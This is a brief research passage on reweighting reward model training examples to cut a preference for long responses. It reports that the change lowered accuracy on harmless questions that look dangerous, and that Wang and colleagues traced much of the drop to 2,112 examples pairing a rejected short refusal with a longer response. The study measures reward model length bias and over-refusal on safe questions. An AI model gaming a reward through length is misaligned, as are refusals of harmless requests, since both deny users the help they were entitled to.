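Weighting examples individually makes side effects easier to investigate. In the reward model, reducing a preference for long responses also lowered accuracy by 44 percentage points on one set of harmless questions that look dangerous. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training examples in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. When they reset those examples to their normal weight and retrained with five seeds, the drop shrank to 13 points, and the reduction in length bias remained.
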